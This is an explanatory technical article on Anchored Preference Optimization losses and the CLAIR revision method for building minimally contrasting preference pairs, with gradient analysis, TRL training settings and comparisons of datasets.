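# Anchored Preference Optimization and CLAIR: controlling likelihood shifts in preference tuning

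## What a preference pair leaves open

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) is a family of training losses for language models, and Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) is a procedure for making the data these losses need. Both are used in preference tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, August 2024) introduced both. The team worked at Ghent University, Stanford University and the company Contextual AI, and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the final version in April 2025. The paper starts from the premise that a comparison between two answers carries less information than the usual training methods need.

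### The reward and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, the chosen response y_w (w for "winning") and the rejected response y_l (l for "losing"). A person or another language model chose between them. The model being trained is called the target model. A frozen copy of it from before training, called the reference model, serves as the baseline.

A language model gives every possible response y to a prompt x a likelihood, π(y | x). This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words and word fragments), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Preference tuning changes these likelihoods. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the target model to score well on it, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference model.

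Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalized problem has a known best solution, in which the target model's likelihood for y equals the reference likelihood times exp(r/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward r gives β times a log-ratio of likelihoods, plus β log Z(x). They then assumed the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, under which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a reward that anyone can compute from the two models:

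r(x, y) = β log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π_θ is the target model, with θ its adjustable parameters, and π_ref is the reference model. The reward is zero when training starts, positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. Writing r_w and r_l for the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on one pair is

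L_DPO = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset, and the loss falls whenever the gap r_w − r_l grows.

Only the gap appears in the formula. A gap of 2 brings the loss from 0.693, its value at the start, down to 0.127, and there are three different ways to get there:

| What happens to the likelihoods | r_w | r_l | Gap | DPO loss |
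|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both rise, chosen by more | +3 | +1 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both fall, rejected by more | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0.127 |

At β = 0.1, the setting in the APO experiments, a reward of −1 means the log-likelihood of the whole response has dropped by 10, so the response is about 22,000 times less likely than before training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the three outcomes may be very different models, but DPO gives all three the same loss.

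Rafailov and colleagues knew that comparisons leave the level of the reward open, but argued that this was harmless because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the best model. This holds when the constant is added to every response, because probabilities must sum to one. But a dataset labels only two of the many possible responses to a prompt, and both can lose likelihood as long as unlabeled ones gain it. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They split the DPO loss into a term that favors preferred responses and a regularizer that keeps the target model near the reference, and show that the ambiguity arises because standard practice computes the regularizer on the labeled responses alone. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem as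 having one equation for two unknown probabilities.

### Falling likelihoods

The third row of the table is common in practice. In the *DPO Trainer* page of the documentation for TRL, its widely used training library, Hugging Face warns that DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely. Rafailov and colleagues had described DPO in terms of the first row, since each update combines a push up on the chosen response with a push down on the rejected one.

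Two works from early 2024 shaped the discussion that the APO paper joined. Pal and colleagues (2024) reported that DPO can lower the likelihood of the chosen response, and tied the effect to pairs whose texts are nearly the same. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, analyzed the loss theoretically, without experiments. They took its derivatives with respect to each response's likelihood ratio, π_θ/π_ref, and found that the size of the chosen ratio's gradient equals that of the rejected ratio's gradient multiplied by the rejected ratio over the chosen ratio. Once training has begun to work, this factor is below one and shrinking, so DPO teaches a model to avoid rejected responses faster than it teaches it to produce chosen ones. This explains why the chosen response's likelihood rises slowly, but not why it falls. With respect to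 the log-likelihoods, the two gradients are equal and opposite, and the chosen response's gradient always favors raising its likelihood.

The likelihood of the chosen response can fall because both responses share the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step on a single pair changes the chosen log-likelihood in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l. If the gradients overlap enough that g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², the step lowers the likelihood of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one.

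*From r to Q* (2024) argues that the fall should be expected. Averaged over the reference model's own outputs, the reward equals −β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the reference and the target model, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. Practitioners often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before running DPO, which makes those responses typical outputs of the reference model, and their average reward then has to drop. Results from a test on Reddit summaries with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia are consistent with this argument. Rewards for both responses fell when fine-tuning came first, and the chosen rewards stayed above zero when it did not. The argument applies less well when the chosen responses come from another model and look nothing like the reference model's own output.

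When chosen responses become less likely, the harm depends on what becomes more likely in their place. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the usual name, likelihood displacement, for a drop in the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses while the loss also drops. They call displacement benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

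Their simplest experiments train on one prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Long texts and conflicting examples can't explain this result, because the setup has neither. Their analysis suggests that it happens because "No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction can favor a token of opposite meaning.

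In a more worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two responses from the model itself for each unsafe request in SORRY-Bench, marked refusals as preferred, and used a separate reward model to break ties. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. No pair in the data preferred compliance over refusal, but training on which of two refusals was better moved probability away from refusing.

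For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from their theory, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It sums the model's internal vectors separately for the chosen and rejected responses, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen sum. It has the same form as the overlap condition above, with the sign reversed. On subsets of UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, higher scores were associated with larger falls in the likelihood of the chosen response. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the fall. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores prevented the drop in refusals, and raised refusal rates more than adding an imitation term to the loss did.

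Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has a good record in general instruction tuning, which suggests that displacement there is often benign. Mathematics may be an exception. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO hurt mathematical and reasoning performance, and notes that such problems have few correct responses for the probability to move to.

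Work from 2026 shows where the probability goes. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) ran DPO on Pythia-410M with a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-likelihood of chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected ones by 26.35, so the gap grew by 14.45, as intended. But unrelated responses fell by 27.55, while the outputs the model already considered most probable rose by 5.85, so probability became concentrated on a few outputs. In the same setup, Cal-DPO, a variant that also ties the rewards to a fixed target, raised the chosen log-likelihood by about 1 and lowered that of unrelated responses by only 3.02, though its gap was about half as large. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) followed GPT-2 Medium through a thousand passes over 100 pairs, far more repetition than in practical training. Average chosen log-likelihood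 fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and rejected from −258.9 to −436.9, and the chosen responses showed no sign of recovering once the gap was wide.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to a weaker problem, whose penalty for drifting from the original model counts only the labeled responses. In every optimal solution to that problem, each labeled response ends with at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original likelihood, provided that some unlabeled response would earn at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet when each prompt has only two labeled responses. On this account, the form of the penalty causes this drop in likelihood, and a different penalty could prevent it without any change to the data.

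### Two complaints

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that whether the chosen response should become more likely depends on how good it is, and that a preference pair does not contain this information. Most of this literature instead treats a falling chosen likelihood as a defect to repair. They also criticize the data on separate grounds, which their paper discusses first.

Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in many ways, such as length, tone, layout and correctness, and the label does not show which of these differences made one response preferred. This creates a credit assignment problem for training. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, a pair is two replies to the same Reddit post, which may have little in common. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that a pair gives a clearer training signal if its responses differ in little besides what makes one better,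 a property they call minimal contrast. CLAIR aims for this by having a stronger model revise the target model's answer.

DPO can greatly amplify an incidental difference between chosen and rejected responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used it to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO could likewise learn to add formatting if the good answers in a dataset happen to have slightly more of it than the bad ones.

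Ordinary pairs can still be useful. *From r to Q* examines a model trained with DPO on common summary comparisons. When the model was given a summary with two planted errors, a wrong salary and a wrong job level, the wrong words stood out in its token-by-token rewards, and the other words mostly did not. This is a qualitative demonstration on hand-picked examples, but it suggests that irrelevant differences can average out over many pairs when they do not correlate with the preference.

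Minimal contrast is also in tension with evidence that more similar responses carry a greater risk of displacement. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), for example, used pairs that differed by as little as a single noun phrase. The team expected DPO to lower the likelihood of both responses, so they chose APO-zero, the APO loss that pushes the chosen likelihood up and the rejected likelihood down.

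D'Oosterlinck and colleagues illustrate the complaint about quality with numbers. Suppose chosen responses tend to score 8 out of 10 and rejected ones 6, while the target model already writes answers that score 9. The label is right, since 8 beats 6, but making the model more likely to write the chosen responses would make it worse. For a model whose answers score 5, the same chosen responses would be excellent examples to imitate.

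They argue that this happens with real data. They estimate that about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, so naive training on the dataset might harm it. The estimate uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes between pairs of models. It therefore compares models rather than individual responses, and a weak model sometimes writes a good answer, especially when a judge has already picked that answer over its rivals.

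Geng and colleagues later tested a similar worry. They filtered UltraFeedback to remove every response from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the chosen responses, cut the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. Weak chosen responses therefore need not spoil preference tuning, and the warning about naive training looks too strong for DPO. The fine-tuning result, however, fits the example with 9, 8 and 6. Making weak responses more likely hurt the model, but DPO could still learn from the difference between weak and weaker responses.

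## The APO losses and their implementation in TRL

APO keeps DPO's demand for a gap between the two rewards and adds an anchor, a constraint on where a reward itself should go. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count any loss of this kind as a member of the family and focus on two. APO-zero pushes the chosen likelihood up and the rejected likelihood down:

L_zero = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

APO-down pushes both down, the rejected one further:

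L_down = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

APO-zero has a separate term for each reward. In APO-down, the first term decreases as the chosen response becomes less likely, and the second decreases as the gap between the two rewards widens, as the DPO loss does. Both losses equal 0 when training starts and always lie between −1 and 1. Neither is designed to make both responses more likely.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero if the chosen responses are better on average than what the target model would have written, and APO-down if they are worse. APO-zero therefore suits revisions by a stronger model, while APO-down suits answers collected mostly from weaker models. When a judge picks the better of two answers from the target model itself, the chosen one is only slightly above the model's average, so APO-zero still fits the rule, but the choice should matter less.

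The rule picks one variant for a whole dataset, although real datasets mix good and bad chosen responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the variant pair by pair, using an off-the-shelf reward model to score each pair. Applying the rule to each pair would also require a score for the target model's own answer to the same prompt. Because the model should improve during training, a chosen response worth imitating at the start may not be by the end.

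### Gradients and saturation

The slope of the sigmoid is δ(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). It peaks at 0.25 when t = 0 and fades toward zero in both directions. Differentiating the losses, with g_w and g_l again for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods, gives the direction in which one step of gradient descent moves the parameters:

- DPO: β σ(r_l − r_w) (g_w − g_l)
- APO-zero: β [δ(r_w) g_w − δ(r_l) g_l]
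- APO-down: β [(δ(r_w − r_l) − δ(r_w)) g_w − δ(r_w − r_l) g_l]

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print equivalent gradients. The numbers and minima below are calculations from these formulas, not results from their paper.

The table covers the three outcomes that DPO cannot distinguish. A "push" is the factor multiplying g_w or g_l, excluding β, and a positive push raises the likelihood.

| (r_w, r_l) | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-zero push on chosen / rejected | APO-down loss | APO-down push on chosen / rejected |
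|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.127 | −0.462 | +0.197 / −0.197 | −0.150 | −0.092 / −0.105 |
| (3, 1) | 0.127 | −0.222 | +0.045 / −0.197 | 0.072 | +0.060 / −0.105 |
| (−1, −3) | 0.127 | −0.222 | +0.197 / −0.045 | −0.612 | −0.092 / −0.105 |

DPO's pushes are +0.119 and −0.119 in every row. APO-zero's loss is lowest where the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, and APO-down's loss is lowest where both became less likely. For a fixed gap between the two rewards, APO-zero's loss is lowest when they are equally far from zero on opposite sides, while APO-down's loss keeps falling as both rewards drop, though more and more slowly.

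APO-zero gives the other two outcomes the same loss, so it does not penalize a fall in the chosen response's likelihood more than a rise in the rejected one's. But in the last row, where both responses have become less likely, it pushes the chosen one up more than four times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down.

At the first step of APO-down, both rewards are zero, so δ(r_w − r_l) and δ(r_w) are both 0.25 and the net push on the chosen response is zero. The loss pushes only the rejected response down. Once r_l has fallen, the gap term has a smaller slope than the chosen term, so the loss pushes the chosen response down too. For a fixed negative r_l, the loss reaches its minimum at r_w = r_l/2, where the two slopes are equal because δ is symmetric. If the rejected reward is −4, APO-down lowers the chosen reward toward −2 and would raise it if it fell below −2.

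The middle row is an exception. At (3, 1), APO-down pushes the chosen reward up because σ(r_w) is nearly flat at 3 and the gap term dominates. This should be rare, since the loss always pushes the rejected reward down.

The δ factors also shrink APO's gradients on a pair whose rewards have moved far from zero in either direction. If training on other pairs has driven the winning response's reward to −5 and the losing response's to 5, DPO weights the gradient on each response by almost 1, its maximum. APO-zero weights it by 0.0066, about 150 times less. With the rewards reversed, so that the pair is well ordered, APO-zero's weight is still 0.0066 and DPO's is only 0.00005. DPO therefore concentrates on the pairs it gets wrong, whereas APO-zero gives the most weight to pairs whose rewards are still near zero.

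D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cite a theory that this kind of saturation makes training more robust. That is plausible for mislabeled pairs, since training on the rest of the data may well push the model against their labels. But saturation also weakens the training signal from hard pairs that are correctly labeled. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) instead proposes APO-hinge-zero, which combines APO-zero with a hinge loss to concentrate on hard examples.

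The loss saturates early for long responses. Its gradient with respect to the reward falls to half its peak at a reward of about ±1.76. With β = 0.1, that corresponds to a change of 17.6 in the log-likelihood of the whole response. A 400-token response reaches an increase of that size when each token's probability rises by about 4.5% on average.

The APO losses saturate on misordered pairs because they omit the logarithm that DPO applies to the sigmoid, not because of the anchor. A loss that anchored both rewards but kept the logarithm, −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), would keep pushing a misordered pair toward the correct order. DPO and APO-zero therefore differ in both the anchor and the logarithm, so a better score for APO-zero is not enough by itself to show that the anchor was responsible.

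### KTO-pair and unpaired APO-zero

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable. It pushes the reward of a desirable response above a moving threshold, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the target and reference models, and the reward of an undesirable one below it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues turned it into a loss on pairs, KTO-pair:

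L_KTO-pair = −σ(r_w − β KL) − σ(β KL − r_l)

If KL is zero, this loss equals APO-zero minus 1, so the two losses have the same gradient at the start of training. The threshold rises as the model moves away from the reference. The chosen reward must then be further above zero to give the same loss, while a somewhat positive rejected reward is penalized less.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works well without first doing supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, whereas DPO benefited from it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that this is because KTO already pushes the model toward the chosen responses, while DPO does not guarantee that their likelihood will rise. By the same reasoning, KTO could damage a strong model if the "desirable" responses are worse than the model's own.

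Unpaired APO-zero is KTO without the KL term. Its loss is −σ(r) for a desirable response and σ(r) for an undesirable one, up to a constant. In *Comparison*, D'Oosterlinck (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each loss. On the pairs made by judging the model's own answers, training took 830 minutes with unpaired APO-zero and 1,180 with KTO, about 42% longer, because KTO has to estimate the KL divergence during training.

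### From gradients to likelihoods

All these formulas control the direction of a push on each response, but shared parameters mean that they do not guarantee where its likelihood ends up. A small APO-zero step on a single pair changes the chosen log-likelihood in proportion to

δ(r_w) ‖g_w‖² − δ(r_l) g_w·g_l

At the start of training, both δ factors are 0.25, and APO-zero's first step has the same direction as DPO's and half the length. It therefore makes the chosen response less likely under the same condition as DPO, when g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². APO-zero gives the chosen response extra protection only later, if the rejected reward has moved further from zero than the chosen reward. With a chosen reward of −1 and a rejected reward of −3, g_w·g_l would have to be more than four times ‖g_w‖² for a step to make the chosen response less likely. If both rewards are −3, there is no extra protection.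 In practice, each step combines many pairs and an optimizer such as RMSProp rescales the gradient, so these conditions describe a tendency.

To see how likelihoods changed, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked rewards on 100 held-out pairs from each of their four datasets. Every loss widened the gap between chosen and rejected rewards on every dataset. APO-zero consistently gave the highest rewards for both chosen and rejected responses, and APO-down the lowest. DPO's rewards followed APO-zero's early on, as expected from their matching first step, and then fell toward APO-down's.

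APO-zero left rejected responses with higher rewards than the other losses did, even though it pushes them down. This is probably because the model uses the same parameters for both responses, so pushing up a chosen response also raises a similar rejected one. The ranking supports the claim that APO gives more control over likelihoods than DPO does. It does not show whether APO-zero keeps the chosen reward above zero, as the anchor is meant to do.

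How easily it can do so depends on where the responses came from. *From r to Q* showed that the average reward of the reference model's own outputs cannot be positive. CLAIR samples its rejected responses from the target model before training, which is the reference model. If the sampling was plain, without a lowered temperature, the average rejected reward on held-out prompts must be zero or negative whatever the loss, while the average reward of the chosen revisions can rise. When both responses are the model's own samples, the limit applies to their combined average, so the average chosen reward can be positive only if the average rejected reward is at least as far below zero.

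D'Oosterlinck's runs with unpaired APO-zero fit this pattern. He reports that on CLAIR pairs, desirable rewards rose smoothly above zero and undesirable ones fell below it. In his charts for the model's own judged answers, the axis for held-out chosen rewards runs from 0 down to −2, which suggests that chosen responses became less likely even though the loss was designed to make them more likely. These runs are only indirect evidence about the paired loss, but they are a good reason to check the rewards in any new run.

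A response can also become more likely during training and still be less likely than the other response in the pair. Before training on CLAIR, the model's own answers, which are the rejected ones, have a high likelihood and the revisions a low one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the rejected answers were still more likely after training, although the reward gap had become positive. A loss without a reference model compares the likelihoods directly, so it would still treat such pairs as wrongly ordered and keep raising the likelihood of the revisions relative to the rejected answers.

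### Training with TRL

TRL supports both losses in its DPO trainer, through the setting `loss_type="apo_zero"` or `loss_type="apo_down"`. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point users there from their own GitHub repository, ContextualAI/CLAIR_and_APO, and give a one-line command that trains a small model on the CLAIR data. The following configuration comes close to the paper's settings on a machine with eight GPUs:

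```python
from trl import DPOConfig

training_args = DPOConfig(
    loss_type="apo_zero",           # or "apo_down"
    beta=0.1,
    learning_rate=2e-7,
    per_device_train_batch_size=2,  # 8 GPUs x 2 = 16 pairs
    optim="rmsprop",
    num_train_epochs=18,
    max_length=1024,                # prompt and response together
    save_strategy="epoch",
    eval_strategy="epoch",          # needs an eval_dataset
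)
```

Several of these values differ from the defaults that Hugging Face lists for the current version:

| Setting | APO experiments | TRL default |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | One run per loss | `sigmoid` (DPO) |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁷, linear decay to 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, linear decay |
| Batch size | 16 in total | 8 per device |
| Optimizer | RMSProp | AdamW |
| Epochs | 18 | 3 |
| Length limit | 512 tokens each for prompt and response | 1,024 tokens for both together |

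TRL's length limits are not equivalent to the paper's. TRL keeps the start of the sequence and cuts the end, so a 900-token prompt leaves only 124 tokens for the response. The paper's setup would have shortened the prompt and kept up to 512 tokens of the response.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index* has a recipe for reproducing the APO paper that uses the right β and learning rate but a batch size of 64 pairs per device. The entry for another method, DiscoPOP, has the same batch size and the same comment about where it came from, so this may be a copying error. With 32,000 pairs, the paper's settings give about 36,000 updates. The recipe leaves the number of epochs at 3, which gives about 1,500 updates on one GPU and fewer than 200 on eight, at the same small learning rate.

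The logged loss can also be misleading, because code may add a constant to a published formula. The KTO loss on Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page is 1 minus a sigmoid, and the loss axis in D'Oosterlinck's charts for the unpaired loss ends at 0.5, the starting value if the desirable term is 1 − σ(r). Adding 1 to the paired APO losses would make them start at 1 instead of 0 and lie between 0 and 2, but it wouldn't change the gradients.

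The logged rewards are more informative. TRL records the average rewards of chosen and rejected responses as `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`. Under APO-zero, the chosen reward should be positive and the rejected reward negative, and under APO-down, both should be negative, with the rejected reward lower. The logged margin and accuracy look equally good in all three outcomes of the earlier table, so they cannot serve as this check. Evaluation on held-out pairs is off by default but worth switching on. For this check, `sync_ref_model` should stay off because it periodically moves the reference model toward the target model, after which a reward of zero no longer means "as likely as before training".

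TRL can also combine losses from a list of loss types and a list of weights. If the chosen rewards still fall under APO-zero, one could add the `sft` loss, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Its gradient does not shrink when the chosen response has lost much of its likelihood, as APO-zero's does. Adding `sft` to APO-down would be counterproductive, because APO-down is meant to lower the likelihood of the chosen response. Each loss has a weight of 1 by default, so the weights may need adjusting.

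In TRL, the APO losses work only with the default penalty for drifting from the reference model, the reverse KL divergence. TRL offers several alternatives, but only for losses built on the difference between the two rewards. There is a mathematical reason for this restriction. Under forward KL, for example, the reward becomes −β divided by the likelihood ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, but not when a loss uses a single reward, as the APO losses do. If the term were left out, an unchanged likelihood would give a reward of −β instead of zero.

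The KTO trainer offers unpaired APO-zero as `loss_type="apo_zero_unpaired"` and automatically splits preference pairs into single labeled responses. This loss doesn't need a KL estimate, which KTO obtains by matching prompts with unrelated responses from the same batch. It can therefore run with one example per device, while KTO needs at least two and a fixed order of examples. The trainer lists no unpaired version of APO-down, so anyone whose "desirable" responses are worse than the model's own answers has to use pairs.

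## CLAIR: making pairs by minimal revision

CLAIR is designed to produce the kind of chosen response that APO-zero suits, one better than the target model's own answer. For each prompt x, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues sample one answer from the target model M, and this becomes the rejected response. They then give the prompt and the answer to a second model, the reviser, whose improved version becomes the chosen response:

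y_l = M(x)

y_w = Reviser(x, y_l)

Nobody checks afterwards which of the two is better. The label rests on the assumption that the reviser improved the answer.

In the experiments, the target model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reviser was GPT-4-turbo. The prompt instructs the reviser to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer" by making it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The reviser should copy everything that needs no correction and not hint that the answer was revised. It first reasons about what to improve and then writes the corrected answer, labeling each part so that a program can separate them. Only the corrected answer goes into the pair.

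Contextual AI's code repository for the paper, *CLAIR and APO* (2024), includes a notebook with the exact model version (gpt-4-0125-preview) and a sampling temperature of 0.7. The notebook demonstrates only the revision step. It revises rejected answers already in UltraFeedback and has no length filter, so anyone who wants pairs like the paper's would need to sample answers from their own target model first, then add the filter.

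The filter removes outputs that break the required format, as well as revisions that change the answer's length too much. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that large length changes happened mainly when GPT-4-turbo misunderstood the prompt, but they do not give the length cutoff. The 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts yielded about 29,000 pairs. Contextual AI lists the public dataset, `ultrafeedback_clair_32k`, with 29,100 rows, despite the "32k" in its name.

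### What GPT-4-turbo changed

In the main example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' paper, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first said that 2 of the 5 restaurants were in Paris, then one line later correctly counted 3 and named them. GPT-4-turbo's revision kept the outline and corrected the first count, which is the kind of fix CLAIR aims for. But it also dropped a closing question to the user and added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which nothing in the table supports. The answer grew from about 140 words to about 170. Because the pair has only one label, training on it rewards the unsupported remark as well as the corrected count.

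Other revisions are less minimal. In the first pair of the released dataset, the user asks the model to play a dungeon master and set a puzzle. The opening of the answer contained no obvious error, yet GPT-4-turbo reworded most of it, changing "a realm of wonder and peril" to "a realm brimming with wonder and edged with danger". In the notebook, it rewrote the opening of an essay on the 1929 stock market crash and added a bold section heading. It also wrote in its reasoning that the essay misdated the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act, although the essay's date, 1930, is correct. The problem is that the act became law after the crash.

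CLAIR revises every answer, good or bad, and its revision prompt always includes an instruction to make the text more engaging. When an answer has no errors, the reviser can change little except style. DPO can greatly amplify small formatting differences, so if the reviser consistently adds ornate wording, the target model could learn to do the same.

### Three comparison datasets

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three more datasets from the same prompts. For the on-policy judge dataset, they sampled two answers from the target model and had GPT-4-turbo pick the better one, using the same three criteria and again reasoning first. For the off-policy judge dataset, they used answers from other models that were already ranked in UltraFeedback. In Stronger Preferred, the rejected response is the target model's answer, as in CLAIR, but the chosen response is one GPT-4-turbo wrote without seeing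 that answer. Stronger Preferred is the main control for CLAIR, because the chosen responses in both datasets come from the same strong model.

| Dataset | Rejected response | Chosen response | Pairs | Jaccard similarity (%) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Target model's answer | GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 29,000 | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Worse of two target-model answers | Better of the two | 32,000 | 39.06 | 1,258 |
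| Off-policy judge | Worse of two answers from other models | Better of the two | 29,000 | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | Target model's answer | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | 29,000 | 24.35 | 1,607 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in at least one. Levenshtein (edit) distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. Pairs with minimal contrast should have high Jaccard similarity and low Levenshtein distance.

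D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that CLAIR has the best contrast "by a wide margin". That is fair for Stronger Preferred, whose edit distance is 45% higher than CLAIR's. But CLAIR's lead over the on-policy judge dataset is modest, at 4 points of similarity and a 12% lower edit distance, because two answers from the same model already share much of their vocabulary. The similarity and edit distance figures for the off-policy pairs conflict because those answers are shorter. Short texts need fewer edits even when they have little in common, so edit distance makes these pairs look closer than they are.

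CLAIR's revisions are also minimal only in a relative sense. The average distance of 1,108 characters is roughly 180 English words, and on average more than half of the distinct tokens in a pair appear in only one of the responses. Neither measure distinguishes a corrected number from a decorative phrase, so together they show that the responses are similar but not that the remaining differences matter.

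### What else revision changes

The comparison with Stronger Preferred is meant to isolate contrast, but a revised answer also keeps some of the target model's wording and often its outline, so the model has less to learn. Even so, the target model assigns low likelihoods to the revisions at the start of training, as it does to GPT-4-turbo's own answers.

Revising also differs from answering from scratch because GPT-4-turbo reasons about a draft's faults before writing. This may produce a better answer, or it may tie GPT-4-turbo to a poor approach in the draft. The paper does not compare the quality of the two sets of chosen responses, and it describes the length filter only for revisions. Differences in quality or length could therefore explain part of any gap between models trained on the two datasets.

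In both datasets, the chosen text always comes from GPT-4-turbo and the rejected text from the target model, so any habit of GPT-4-turbo's can become a clue to the label. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) shows that always choosing one source's answers can make a model worse, though it did not test revisions. It paired answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT with those from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct and always labeled Gemma's as chosen. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's, from 14.15 to 10.31. When a reward model labeled each of the same pairs instead, the score rose to 20.01. The two sources differed consistently in style, with more emojis in Gemma's answers, for example, and the trained model picked up these differences.

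Part of that drop probably came from wrong labels, since the reward model preferred Mistral's answer in about 30% of pairs. Revisions by a much stronger model should produce fewer wrong labels. They also leave fewer style differences to learn, but the remaining ones can still be consistent across pairs.

### How large a revision should be

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much a revision changes an answer and how much it improves it. A small edit isolates the improvement, but some answers need a larger one. They do not know how much revision is best for training, and suggest making several versions of the CLAIR dataset with increasingly heavy revisions.

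Huang and Goyal come close to this experiment by choosing among existing answers instead of revising them. They score a pair by how much useful difference it contains relative to its total difference:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the gap between the two responses' scores from a separate reward model, e is their edit distance in tokens, and p is the absolute difference between their log-likelihoods under the reference model. Across the models they trained, gains on AlpacaEval correlated with DCRM at 0.59. The correlations with its parts were 0.43 for r, −0.51 for e and −0.55 for p, so closer pairs tended to go with larger gains.

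But in a test by Huang and Goyal, the difference in quality between the two answers mattered far more than textual closeness. They sampled five answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained it on the pair with the highest DCRM, which raised its AlpacaEval score from 12.57 to 22.41. When they dropped the quality difference r from the formula and picked the closest pair, the score reached only 14.81, because this removed useful differences along with irrelevant ones. Dropping the edit distance instead gave 24.04, although scores on two other benchmarks fell.

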